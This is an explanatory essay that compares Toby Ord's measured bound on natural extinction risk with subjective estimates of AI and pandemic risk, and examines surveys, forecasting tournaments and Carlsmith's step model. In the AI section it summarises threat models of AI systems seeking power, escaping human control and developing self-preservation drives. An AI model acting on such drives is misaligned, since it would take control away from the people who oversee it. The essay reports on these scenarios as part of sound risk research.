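# Comparing a measured bound on natural extinction risk with subjective estimates of technological risk

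## The comparison and the two kinds of number in it

Researchers who study human extinction usually sort its possible causes into two groups. Natural causes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, threatened people long before they had much technology. Human-made causes are newer, and include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. The best-known comparison of the two groups comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the total natural risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 and the total human-made risk at about 1 in 6, which is nearly 1,700 times higher. Ord himself writes "about a thousand times" in the book, and the Effective Altruism Forum repeats that phrase in its entry *Anthropogenic existential risk*.

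Humans have survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. That record sets an upper bound on natural extinction risk, because surviving so long would have been very unlikely if the hazards were severe. There is no such record for advanced AI or engineered pandemics, so people estimate those risks by judgement.

Critics object to combining the two figures in one ratio, because evidence supports the limit on natural risk, while the estimate of technological risk is an opinion about unprecedented events. They say the ratio looks like a measurement and makes people overconfident about how much greater technological risk is. One reply is that anyone who has to act on such risks must use subjective estimates. Another is that the comparison can still guide action even if the ratio is unreliable.

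### Ord's table

Both totals come from a table in chapter 6 of the book. Michael Aird (2020), who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, copied the table into a public database of existential risk estimates. Each figure is Ord's estimate of the chance that a given cause will bring about an existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, by 2120.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
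|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
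| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total human-made risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

"Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Its estimated risk is 1,000 times the natural total, and that of engineered pandemics is about 330 times the natural total. Together they make up about 70% of the sum of the human-made rows. Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the natural total. The totals are rounded. The human-made rows add up to about 19%, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is about 18%, but the listed total of 1 in 6 is about 17%.

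Ord did not intend the table for that sort of arithmetic. In the caption, Ord tells readers to treat the estimates as showing the right order of magnitude (roughly the right power of ten) and adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird thought even this was overconfident, and suggested that a careful person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude of some of these risks after years of research. One reader replied that Ord's two caveats amount to the same claim, since rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most about 3.16, the square root of ten.

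Ord said more about the status of the numbers in a podcast interview, published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). In the chapters on single risks, Ord tried to give the scientific figures, such as astronomers' odds of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. Ord "cordoned off" personal estimates in the table, and did not expect the book's arguments to force a reader to the same numbers. Ord printed them because words like "serious" leave a reader unable to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a far larger one. Ord's best guess of 1 in 6 already allows for humanity waking up to the danger and acting on it. If people carry on mostly ignoring these risks, Ord's guess is about 1 in 3, which would double the ratio.

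### What the figures count

*Natural risk* here means the chance of human extinction from causes our ancestors also faced: asteroids, supervolcanoes, and natural disease. *Technological risk* means the chance of extinction or existential catastrophe from human inventions, here mainly advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Ord's total for human-made risk is broader and also includes risks such as climate change and biodiversity loss.

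Disease is hard to classify as either a natural or a technological risk. A new virus may come from an animal, as viruses always have, but crowded cities and air travel now help it spread, while far better medicine helps contain it. Ord kept "naturally" arising pandemics out of the natural total because the long record of human survival no longer applies cleanly to them. Counting them as natural would double total natural risk to about 1 in 5,000 and cut the ratio to a little over 800.

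*Extinction* means that no humans are left. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord's two examples that leave survivors are a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a dystopia with no way out. People easily confuse the two terms. When Wiblin read the table aloud in the interview, he described it as giving the chance of human extinction, and Ord added the other outcomes in his answer. Ord also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return rather than to the deaths. For an approaching asteroid, that would be the last day when launching a deflection mission or starting to stockpile food could still have helped.

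The figures also cover different time periods. Ord's are per century, while the main scientific work on natural risk gives its results per year. For small probabilities, a century's risk is about a hundred times a year's, so an annual chance of 1 in 870,000 becomes roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. This shortcut is less accurate for large probabilities, because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen again. A constant annual risk that adds up to 1 in 6 over a century is about 1 in 550, while dividing by a hundred gives 1 in 600. Failing to convert at all causes a much larger error. Dividing 1 in 6 per century by 1 in 870,000 per year gives a ratio of 145,000, which is about a hundred times too high.

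An annual average also suits some risks better than others. Asteroids hit Earth at about the same rate from one century to the next. Ord did not see the risks from AI or engineered pandemics as roughly constant in this way. He said in 2020 that neither was likely to cause a catastrophe the following year, though both might well do so within a hundred years.

### Frequency and credence, bound and best guess

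A *frequency* is how often something happens in a series of similar cases. If a fair die is rolled several thousand times, about one roll in six will be a three, and anyone can check this by counting. A *credence*, or subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. Someone who has lost their keys may be 80% sure that they are in yesterday's coat. The keys are either there or not, so there is no series to count. The 80% describes what this person has reason to expect, and someone else who remembers hearing keys drop in the hall could sensibly give a different number.

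Credences about single events can still be tested if there are enough of them. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023), an article by a data scientist for the website The Conversation, uses weather forecasts to show how. One can collect all the days for which a forecaster gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain and check whether it rained on about a sixth of them. One can't do this for human extinction, and the article concludes that nobody has a basis for thinking Ord's values are correct in this sense, although readers can still take them as a ranking of how likely Ord finds each danger.

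The natural figures are partly credences too, because there are no past human extinctions to count. For asteroids there is something close to a frequency, because craters on the Moon preserve a history of impacts. The same article reports that Jean-Marc Salotti used that history in 2022 to put the odds of an extinction-level strike in the next century at around 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure is 1 in a million, but it includes comets, which are harder to track, and has to allow for what people would do after an impact and whether they would survive. For natural risk, though, the survival record limits how far wrong such judgements can be, at least on the high side.

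That limit is an *upper bound*, not a best guess. A suitcase that has passed an airline's 23-kilogram check weighs no more than 23 kilograms. Its owner's best guess might be 15, but the check doesn't confirm that, and the case could be nearly empty. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of our species to calculate an upper bound on the chance of natural extinction. They concluded that the chance in any one year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, they got a probable limit of 1 in 870,000. Per century, those limits are about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Ord's 1 in 10,000 is a best guess that lies below all three.

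The survival record sets no upper bound of this sort on technological risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer "no similar guarantee" for dangers our ancestors did not face. The record sets no lower bound either. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, it does not show that human-made risks are high. Suppose a person starts out fairly worried about both asteroids and AI. Two thousand centuries without an asteroid causing human extinction are a good reason to drop most of the worry about asteroids, but they leave the worry about AI about where it was. Whether that worry was reasonable to begin with depends on separate arguments.

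### Who makes the comparison, and what depends on it

Ord made a more modest version of the claim five years before the book. In the abstract of his 2015 Cambridge lecture, *Will we cause our own extinction?*, he put natural extinction risk below 1% per century and probably below 0.1%. He acknowledged that human-made risk is very difficult to bound in either direction, but argued that it is at least ten times the natural risk. A factor of ten can be supported by much weaker evidence than a factor of 1,700, and it was enough for Ord to recommend putting human-made risks first.

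AI safety researchers use the same contrast. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that if humanity dies out within a century, human activity will almost certainly have been the cause, since nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not killed everyone yet. The paper supports this with Laplace's law of succession, a rough rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After a hundred centuries without an extinction, the rule gives a chance of at most around 1% for the next century. The figure of 1 in 6 is also used outside these specialist circles. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh, for example, mentioned it in a speech in Melbourne.

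People care about the comparison mostly because money, talent and political attention are limited. If every existential catastrophe is about equally bad, the value of removing one risk relative to another is roughly the ratio of their probabilities. Ord turns this into the Principle of Proportionality, under which the world should divide its resources among risks according to their share of the total risk, provided the risks are equally tractable (equally easy to reduce) or nobody knows which is more so. Applied literally to the table, the rule would put about 1,700 pounds into human-made risks for every pound spent on natural ones. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four members of the effective altruism movement wrote as an exercise in testing the book's sixth chapter, objects that Ord gives no argument for the rule and hardly tries to estimate tractability. The four could not agree whether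 shaky probabilities are better than none or create "a false sense of confidence".

The comparison also enters arguments about how fast to build AI. One might want AI sooner because it could protect humanity from other dangers, so each year of delay would prolong exposure to them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) spreads Ord's total for natural risk over a hundred years, so that waiting one more year for superintelligent AI adds 0.0001% of natural risk. The paper compares this with a reduction in AI risk of about 1% from the extra year of preparation. On these figures, delay would be much safer if natural hazards were the only other threat. But while the survival record supports the 0.0001%, the 1% is an assumption about how much a year of preparation would help.

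*Extinction of the human species* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, also found that the data on natural threats are more robust and point to an extremely low likelihood of extinction. It found far greater uncertainty about human-made threats. The review treats Ord's estimates as informed judgements with some guesswork in them, which is close to how Ord presents them.

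## What the survival record shows and what it assumes

Suppose natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity in every century. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so its chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million. People are still here, so a natural risk that high is very hard to believe.

This argument doesn't depend on a list of known hazards, so it also covers dangers that nobody has discovered yet. That matters because many of the known hazards were identified only recently. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and he saw no particular sign that the discoveries were running out.

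### Working out the limit

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that natural causes have the same small chance of ending humanity every year, a rate they call μ (the Greek letter mu). The chance of surviving for t years is then

exp(−μt)

which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −μt. Fossils supply t. One can then pick a survival chance that seems too small to believe in, and solve for the rate that would produce it.

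For a survival chance of 0.1, μt has to be 2.30. Dividing that by 200,000 years gives a rate of 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 per year, which is the paper's probable limit. For a survival chance of one in a million, μt has to be 13.8, which gives the almost certain limit of 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. Making the survival chance 100,000 times smaller therefore raises the limit only sixfold.

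The limit also depends on when the record starts, because the same calculation on a record ten times as long gives a limit ten times as strict.

| Record starts with | Years | Limit at 0.1, per year | Per century | Limit at one in a million, per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
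| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 430 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

Ord's book gives a version of this limit for general readers. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, we can be extremely confident that natural risk is below 0.34% per century. At exactly that rate, humanity would have had about a 1 in 900 chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so this limit falls between the two limits the scientific paper calculates for our species.

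### Likelihood is not probability

The 0.1 and the one in a million are *relative likelihoods*. A relative likelihood is the probability that we would have survived this long at one extinction rate, divided by the same probability at a very low rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used 1 in 100 million per year as the low rate. The probability of surviving 200,000 years at that rate is 99.8%, so dividing by it hardly changes the numbers.

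A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long if the extinction rate were 1 in 87,000. It is not the chance that the rate is 1 in 87,000 given that humans survived, which is what the reader wants to know.

A coin shows the difference. Someone flips a coin from their pocket and gets ten heads in a row. A two-headed coin would do this every time and a fair coin once in 1,024 tries, so the fair coin has a relative likelihood of about 0.001. But if only one coin in a million has two heads, the odds are still about a thousand to one that this coin is fair, because two-headed coins are rare enough to outweigh the strong evidence from the flips.

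Calculating the probability of an extinction rate therefore requires a *prior*, the probabilities a person gives to different rates before looking at the evidence. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still believe in a rate above 1 in 14,000 after seeing the survival record. That prior would have to be extreme. To end up undecided between 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 100 million, a person would need to start out thinking the higher rate a million times more probable. For the 1 in 87,000 limit, starting odds of ten to one would be enough, so the choice of prior matters much more there.

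Engineers have the same difficulty with a machine that has never broken down. The usual estimate of the average time between failures divides by the number of failures, and *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice*, a guide for defence equipment testers, notes that with no failures this means dividing by zero. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) looked at radiation counts and other measurements in which a detector registers no events, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, and worked out estimates from several priors instead.

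The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all values of μ as equally probable at the start. Multiplying it by exp(−μt), and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives t·exp(−μt). The mean of that distribution is 1/t, which for 200,000 years is 1 in 200,000 per year, or 1 in 2,000 per century. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that 1 in 2,000 is roughly what the record can establish. With a flat prior, the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 per year is also exactly 10%. This match, which depends on the flat prior, is probably one reason people confuse likelihood with probability.

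A flat prior is not neutral, because it gives a yearly risk between 1% and 2% as much weight as one between zero and 1%, although most people would find a yearly risk of 1% absurdly high. One could instead spread belief evenly over powers of ten, from 1 in 100 million per year up to 1 in 100. The mean after seeing the record is then about 1 in 11,000 per century, and the chance of a rate above 1 in 87,000 per year is about 0.6%, compared with 10% under the flat prior. If the range starts at 1 in 10 billion, the same survival record gives a mean of about 1 in 20,000 per century.

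Ready-made rules for estimating the risk of things that have never failed have a similar weakness. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Seth Baum (2022) uses one that puts the chance of failure at 1/(3n) per period after n periods without a failure. For 200,000 years, this gives 1 in 600,000 per year, or 1 in 6,000 per century. Baum also applies the rule to nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old at the time, and gets about 4 in 1,000 per year. The second annual figure is about 2,600 times the first only because the record is that much shorter. The rule would give even a harmless gadget invented last year a 1 in 3 risk, so rules like this can't show that a new technology is more dangerous than a natural hazard.

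### Why there is no lower limit

Humanity's survival so far is about equally likely under any low extinction rate. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10 million, humanity would have had a 98% chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 10 billion, the chance would have been over 99.99%. The first rate is a thousand times the second, but nobody can tell them apart from how long humans have survived.

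Supporting a figure well below the limit takes other evidence. *Summary of The Precipice* suggests counting mass extinctions, on the grounds that only something on that scale could now threaten a species spread across the planet. There have been five in about 540 million years, which comes to one in a million per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked their limits against particular hazards. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the vast lava floods linked to some mass extinctions come every 20 to 30 million years. Both are rarer than even the strictest limit in the table allows.

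Large volcanic eruptions are more common. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 1 in 200 chance per century of one that produces over 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock. Humans have probably lived through about ten of these, so they cannot usually be fatal to the species. Ord estimates that supervolcanoes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, which implies that only about one such eruption in 50 would do so. Survival alone cannot support a figure that low, because humanity would still have had an 11% chance of getting through ten eruptions if each had a one in five chance of killing everyone. Ord's estimate must therefore also depend on volcanology and his own judgement.

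### Has the risk been steady?

The formula assumes a constant extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend this assumption by citing fossil studies in which the lifespans of many groups of species roughly fit a constant risk of extinction. They also show that if the rate has varied, the same calculation still gives a limit on its average over the whole record.

An average can hide a recent rise, though. If a hazard had begun with farming, about 10,000 years ago, the 190,000 years before that would be no test of it. Putting t = 10,000 into the formula gives a limit at 0.1 of about 1 in 4,300 per year, or roughly 2.3% per century, which is 20 times weaker than the limit from the full record.

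This isn't much of a worry for the physical hazards themselves. Baum, who criticises the survival argument on other grounds, accepts that asteroid strikes and eruptions have probably been about equally frequent throughout human history. It would be an odd coincidence if they had become more intense just as civilisation appeared.

### Which ancestors count?

Counting from the origin of *Homo* makes the limit ten times stricter than counting from the origin of modern humans. But the genus includes *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, and it survives as long as any one of its species does. Several of those species died out during the two million years since the genus began. Counting the whole period as survival ignores these extinctions, which is fair when estimating the risk that all humans of every kind die out, but less fair when estimating how long one human species can expect to last.

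Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore looked at how long related species survived. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the wider group of humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. For mammals in general, estimates range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (one species-year is one species surviving for one year). The highest estimate is equivalent to a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year, which is well below the 1 in 87,000 limit for our own species but above the 1 in 870,000 limit for the genus.

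The comparison probably overstates how vulnerable humans are. A species can disappear from the fossil record without a catastrophe by evolving into another one, and our ancestors may have driven some other hominins to extinction. Even so, the limit for the genus depends on more judgement than the limit for the species, and it is the only one close to Ord's 1 in 10,000 per century.

### Could anyone have seen a short record?

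People could only start dating fossils after their species had survived for a long time, so that survival may be weak evidence that extinction risk is low. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made a similar argument in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, that the Earth's long survival does not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found that it loosens their limits by less than a factor of two, unless intelligent observers need an almost fixed length of time to develop, which they thought implausible. Thomas argues that no correction is needed, because long survival is evidence of low risk whether or not anyone could have observed an early extinction.

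### Is modern society more fragile?

Baum's main objection is that the same natural hazards can affect people differently now than they did in the past. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraph systems. The same storm would have done almost nothing to people 20,000 years earlier, but today it could damage power grids and satellites across much of the world. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. Humans must have lived through hundreds of them without noticing, but that doesn't show how much harm the next one will do.

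The same applies to other hazards. Baum counted seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit the Earth and caused some military reaction, and suggests that a country could mistake a similar explosion for a nuclear attack. A disease that once killed a single isolated group, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find, might now spread around the world. Baum concludes that deep history is at most weak evidence about the present risk from nearly all natural hazards.

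Ord thinks humans have mostly become less vulnerable to natural risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, humans lived only in Africa, where a change in that continent's climate might have wiped them out. They now live on many continents, grow many different crops and have far better technology. Baum accepts that these changes will have reduced some of the risks.

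The disagreement is smaller if one separates extinction from collapse. Living all over the planet makes it harder for any disaster to kill everyone, but depending on worldwide supplies of food and power makes it easier for one to bring down civilisation, and most of Baum's examples concern collapse. The 200,000-year record is little help in estimating that risk, since civilisation did not exist for most of that time. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, and modern global civilisation is much younger. Even if civilisation had never collapsed, a 10,000-year record would give only the weak limit of 2.3% per century from the farming example.

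This affects Ord's table because the table counts existential catastrophes, not only extinction. *Summary of The Precipice* says that permanent collapse accounts for most of the danger from supervolcanoes. Supervolcanoes are the largest natural risk in the table, so the survival bound does not cover most of that risk. Ord expects that survivors would very probably rebuild, and if so the gap matters little. Baum and several co-authors were less optimistic in an earlier study, and Baum regards the question as very uncertain.

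Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that their bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. For nuclear war they had to rely on other evidence, such as President Kennedy's guess at the odds during the Cuban Missile Crisis. For natural hazards that modern life has made worse, they show how to use the bound as a partial check. A claim that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction fits the survival record only if modern conditions have multiplied the risk by more than 14 on the most cautious limit, or by more than 870 on the strictest. One can then ask whether such an increase is plausible.

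If modern conditions have more than doubled a natural risk, those conditions account for most of the current risk. One might then count it as human-made, as Ord did with pandemics. The bound on natural risk would still hold, but partly because of how natural risk is defined. Baum would rather drop the distinction between natural and human-made risks. He does not calculate how large the natural risks are and says only that some may be large. He also accepts the central point of the survival argument, that humans would almost certainly not have lasted this long if there were a common natural hazard that nobody could survive.

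### The chance that the argument is wrong

Each of these tests takes on a known weakness, but there could also be one that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, they point out, it really gives the probability on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

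P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives 1 in a million, so the risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

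Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the survival argument fails, and that natural risk would then be 1% per century. This possibility adds 1 in 10,000 per century, as much as Ord's whole natural total. If Ord had made no allowance for such a failure, including it would raise the total to about 1 in 5,000 and cut the ratio from nearly 1,700 to about 840. The same addition would raise the mass-extinction figure of one in a million about a hundredfold, to just over 1 in 10,000. The human-made total would hardly change, because a small chance of error makes little difference to a risk that is already large.

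Both 1% figures are illustrative, but a 1% chance of a flaw isn't excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. The arithmetic of the survival bound takes one line, so an error there is unlikely. Most of the doubt is about the model, particularly its assumption that people are no easier to wipe out than they used to be.

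A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If the survival argument and the mass-extinction argument were independent and each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. If the extinction risk were 1% per century when both failed, the added risk would shrink to one in a million per century. But the two arguments are not independent, because both use the distant past as a guide to what natural hazards would do now. If modern society is much more fragile, both fail. Counting more fossils or craters won't resolve that shared doubt, but studying how a modern food system or power grid would cope with a disaster might help.

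The limit on extinction itself stays low even under harsher assumptions. Someone could reject the genus record, give the survival argument a 10% chance of failing, and put natural extinction risk at 1% per century if it does. If the argument is sound, the species record allows a risk of at most 1 in 870 per century at 0.1. Combining the two cases gives a total risk of only about 1 in 500. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is 20 times lower, and it depends on evidence about particular hazards and on how well survivors would recover from a collapse.

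## How AI extinction risk is estimated and how far the estimates can be checked

There is no survival record for AI, so people estimate its extinction risk in three main ways. Some split the path to a catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Others survey a large group of people once. Others run forecasting tournaments, where participants, unlike survey respondents, see each other's reasons, argue about them and can change their answers.

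### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate from steps in 2021, in a report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to act strategically (65%).
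- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do and still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- The loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

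The arithmetic takes one line:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

Listing the steps shows where two people disagree, but small changes to the probabilities can change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to about 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to about 1.8%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a step like the third is 40% or 50%, so the answer is uncertain by a factor of several even for someone who accepts all the steps. The product also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as someone deliberately using AI to kill everyone.

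Events can show whether some of the steps are true. Someone who thinks the AI agents of 2026 have already confirmed the first two would multiply only the other four probabilities and get about 10%. Those four steps depend mostly on how hard it will be to control systems more capable than today's, and the evidence on that is indirect.

### Surveying researchers and the public

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants who had published AI research. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that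 the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one hides this difference. The question also sets no date, so a 5% risk over all future time can't be converted into the risk per century needed for a comparison with natural risk.

It is also hard to know how well the people who answer such surveys represent their field. For a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. People who find the subject silly or are tired of discussing it may not bother to reply. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone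 answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw future AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The least worried respondents also knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Field suggests that better explanations of those ideas would help, but the worry could also come first, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

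Members of the public give even more varied answers. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

Such answers can change within about an hour, as they did at a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience nearly the same question that Grace's team had used, once before the event and once after. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book it was based on, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, 60% raised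 their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

People who attend such a talk are not typical, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. Still, the same people gave noticeably different answers an hour apart. They had heard arguments in between, which is a good reason to change one's mind, but another speaker's arguments might have moved them the other way.

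### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to improve on surveys was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast first alone and then in teams, and the organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that improved others' forecasts.

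Paying forecasters for accuracy about extinction is difficult because nobody would be alive to be paid if it happened. The tournament's organisers partly solved this with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In earlier research on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It works best when more effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to predict each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that more effort helps much on AI risk, where there is little evidence to find. They add that future participants can now simply copy the tournament's published medians.

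For extinction caused by AI by 2100, participants gave these estimates:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the experts disagreed with each other more than the two medians suggest. The highest quarter of their estimates were at least 48 times as high as the lowest quarter. Answers about the near future varied even more. A chart in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

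*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. If participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future, pooling their evidence should have brought them closer together, unless they began with very different assumptions. The article suggests that they were instead looking for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no result would ever prove them wrong.

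Two findings support this explanation. Participants who felt strongly that AI is dangerous made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The first finding could also reflect consistent reasoning, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the middle of the century should give a low probability for the next few years and a high one for 2100. The second is harder to account for in another way, because participants could have learned about other people's forecasts during four months of conversation.

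Shortly before the tournament, some of its organisers (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. A large gap was expected because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of the disagreement came from differences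 in worldview that go beyond AI, which a few test results by 2030 are unlikely to resolve.

### Percentages or odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, between the estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

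The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The examples may have drawn people towards very small numbers. The format may also have an effect, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 and see "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects by adding one group that gets percentages with the examples and another that gets "1 in X" without them.

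The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. It would put the risk from AI below Ord's estimate for asteroids, and a list with entries about lightning and presidents seems unlikely to have taught respondents that much about AI. More plausibly, many people have only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, and the number they give depends on the form of the question. This could also explain why 1% was the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' survey, since it is the smallest answer above zero for someone who thinks in whole percentages.

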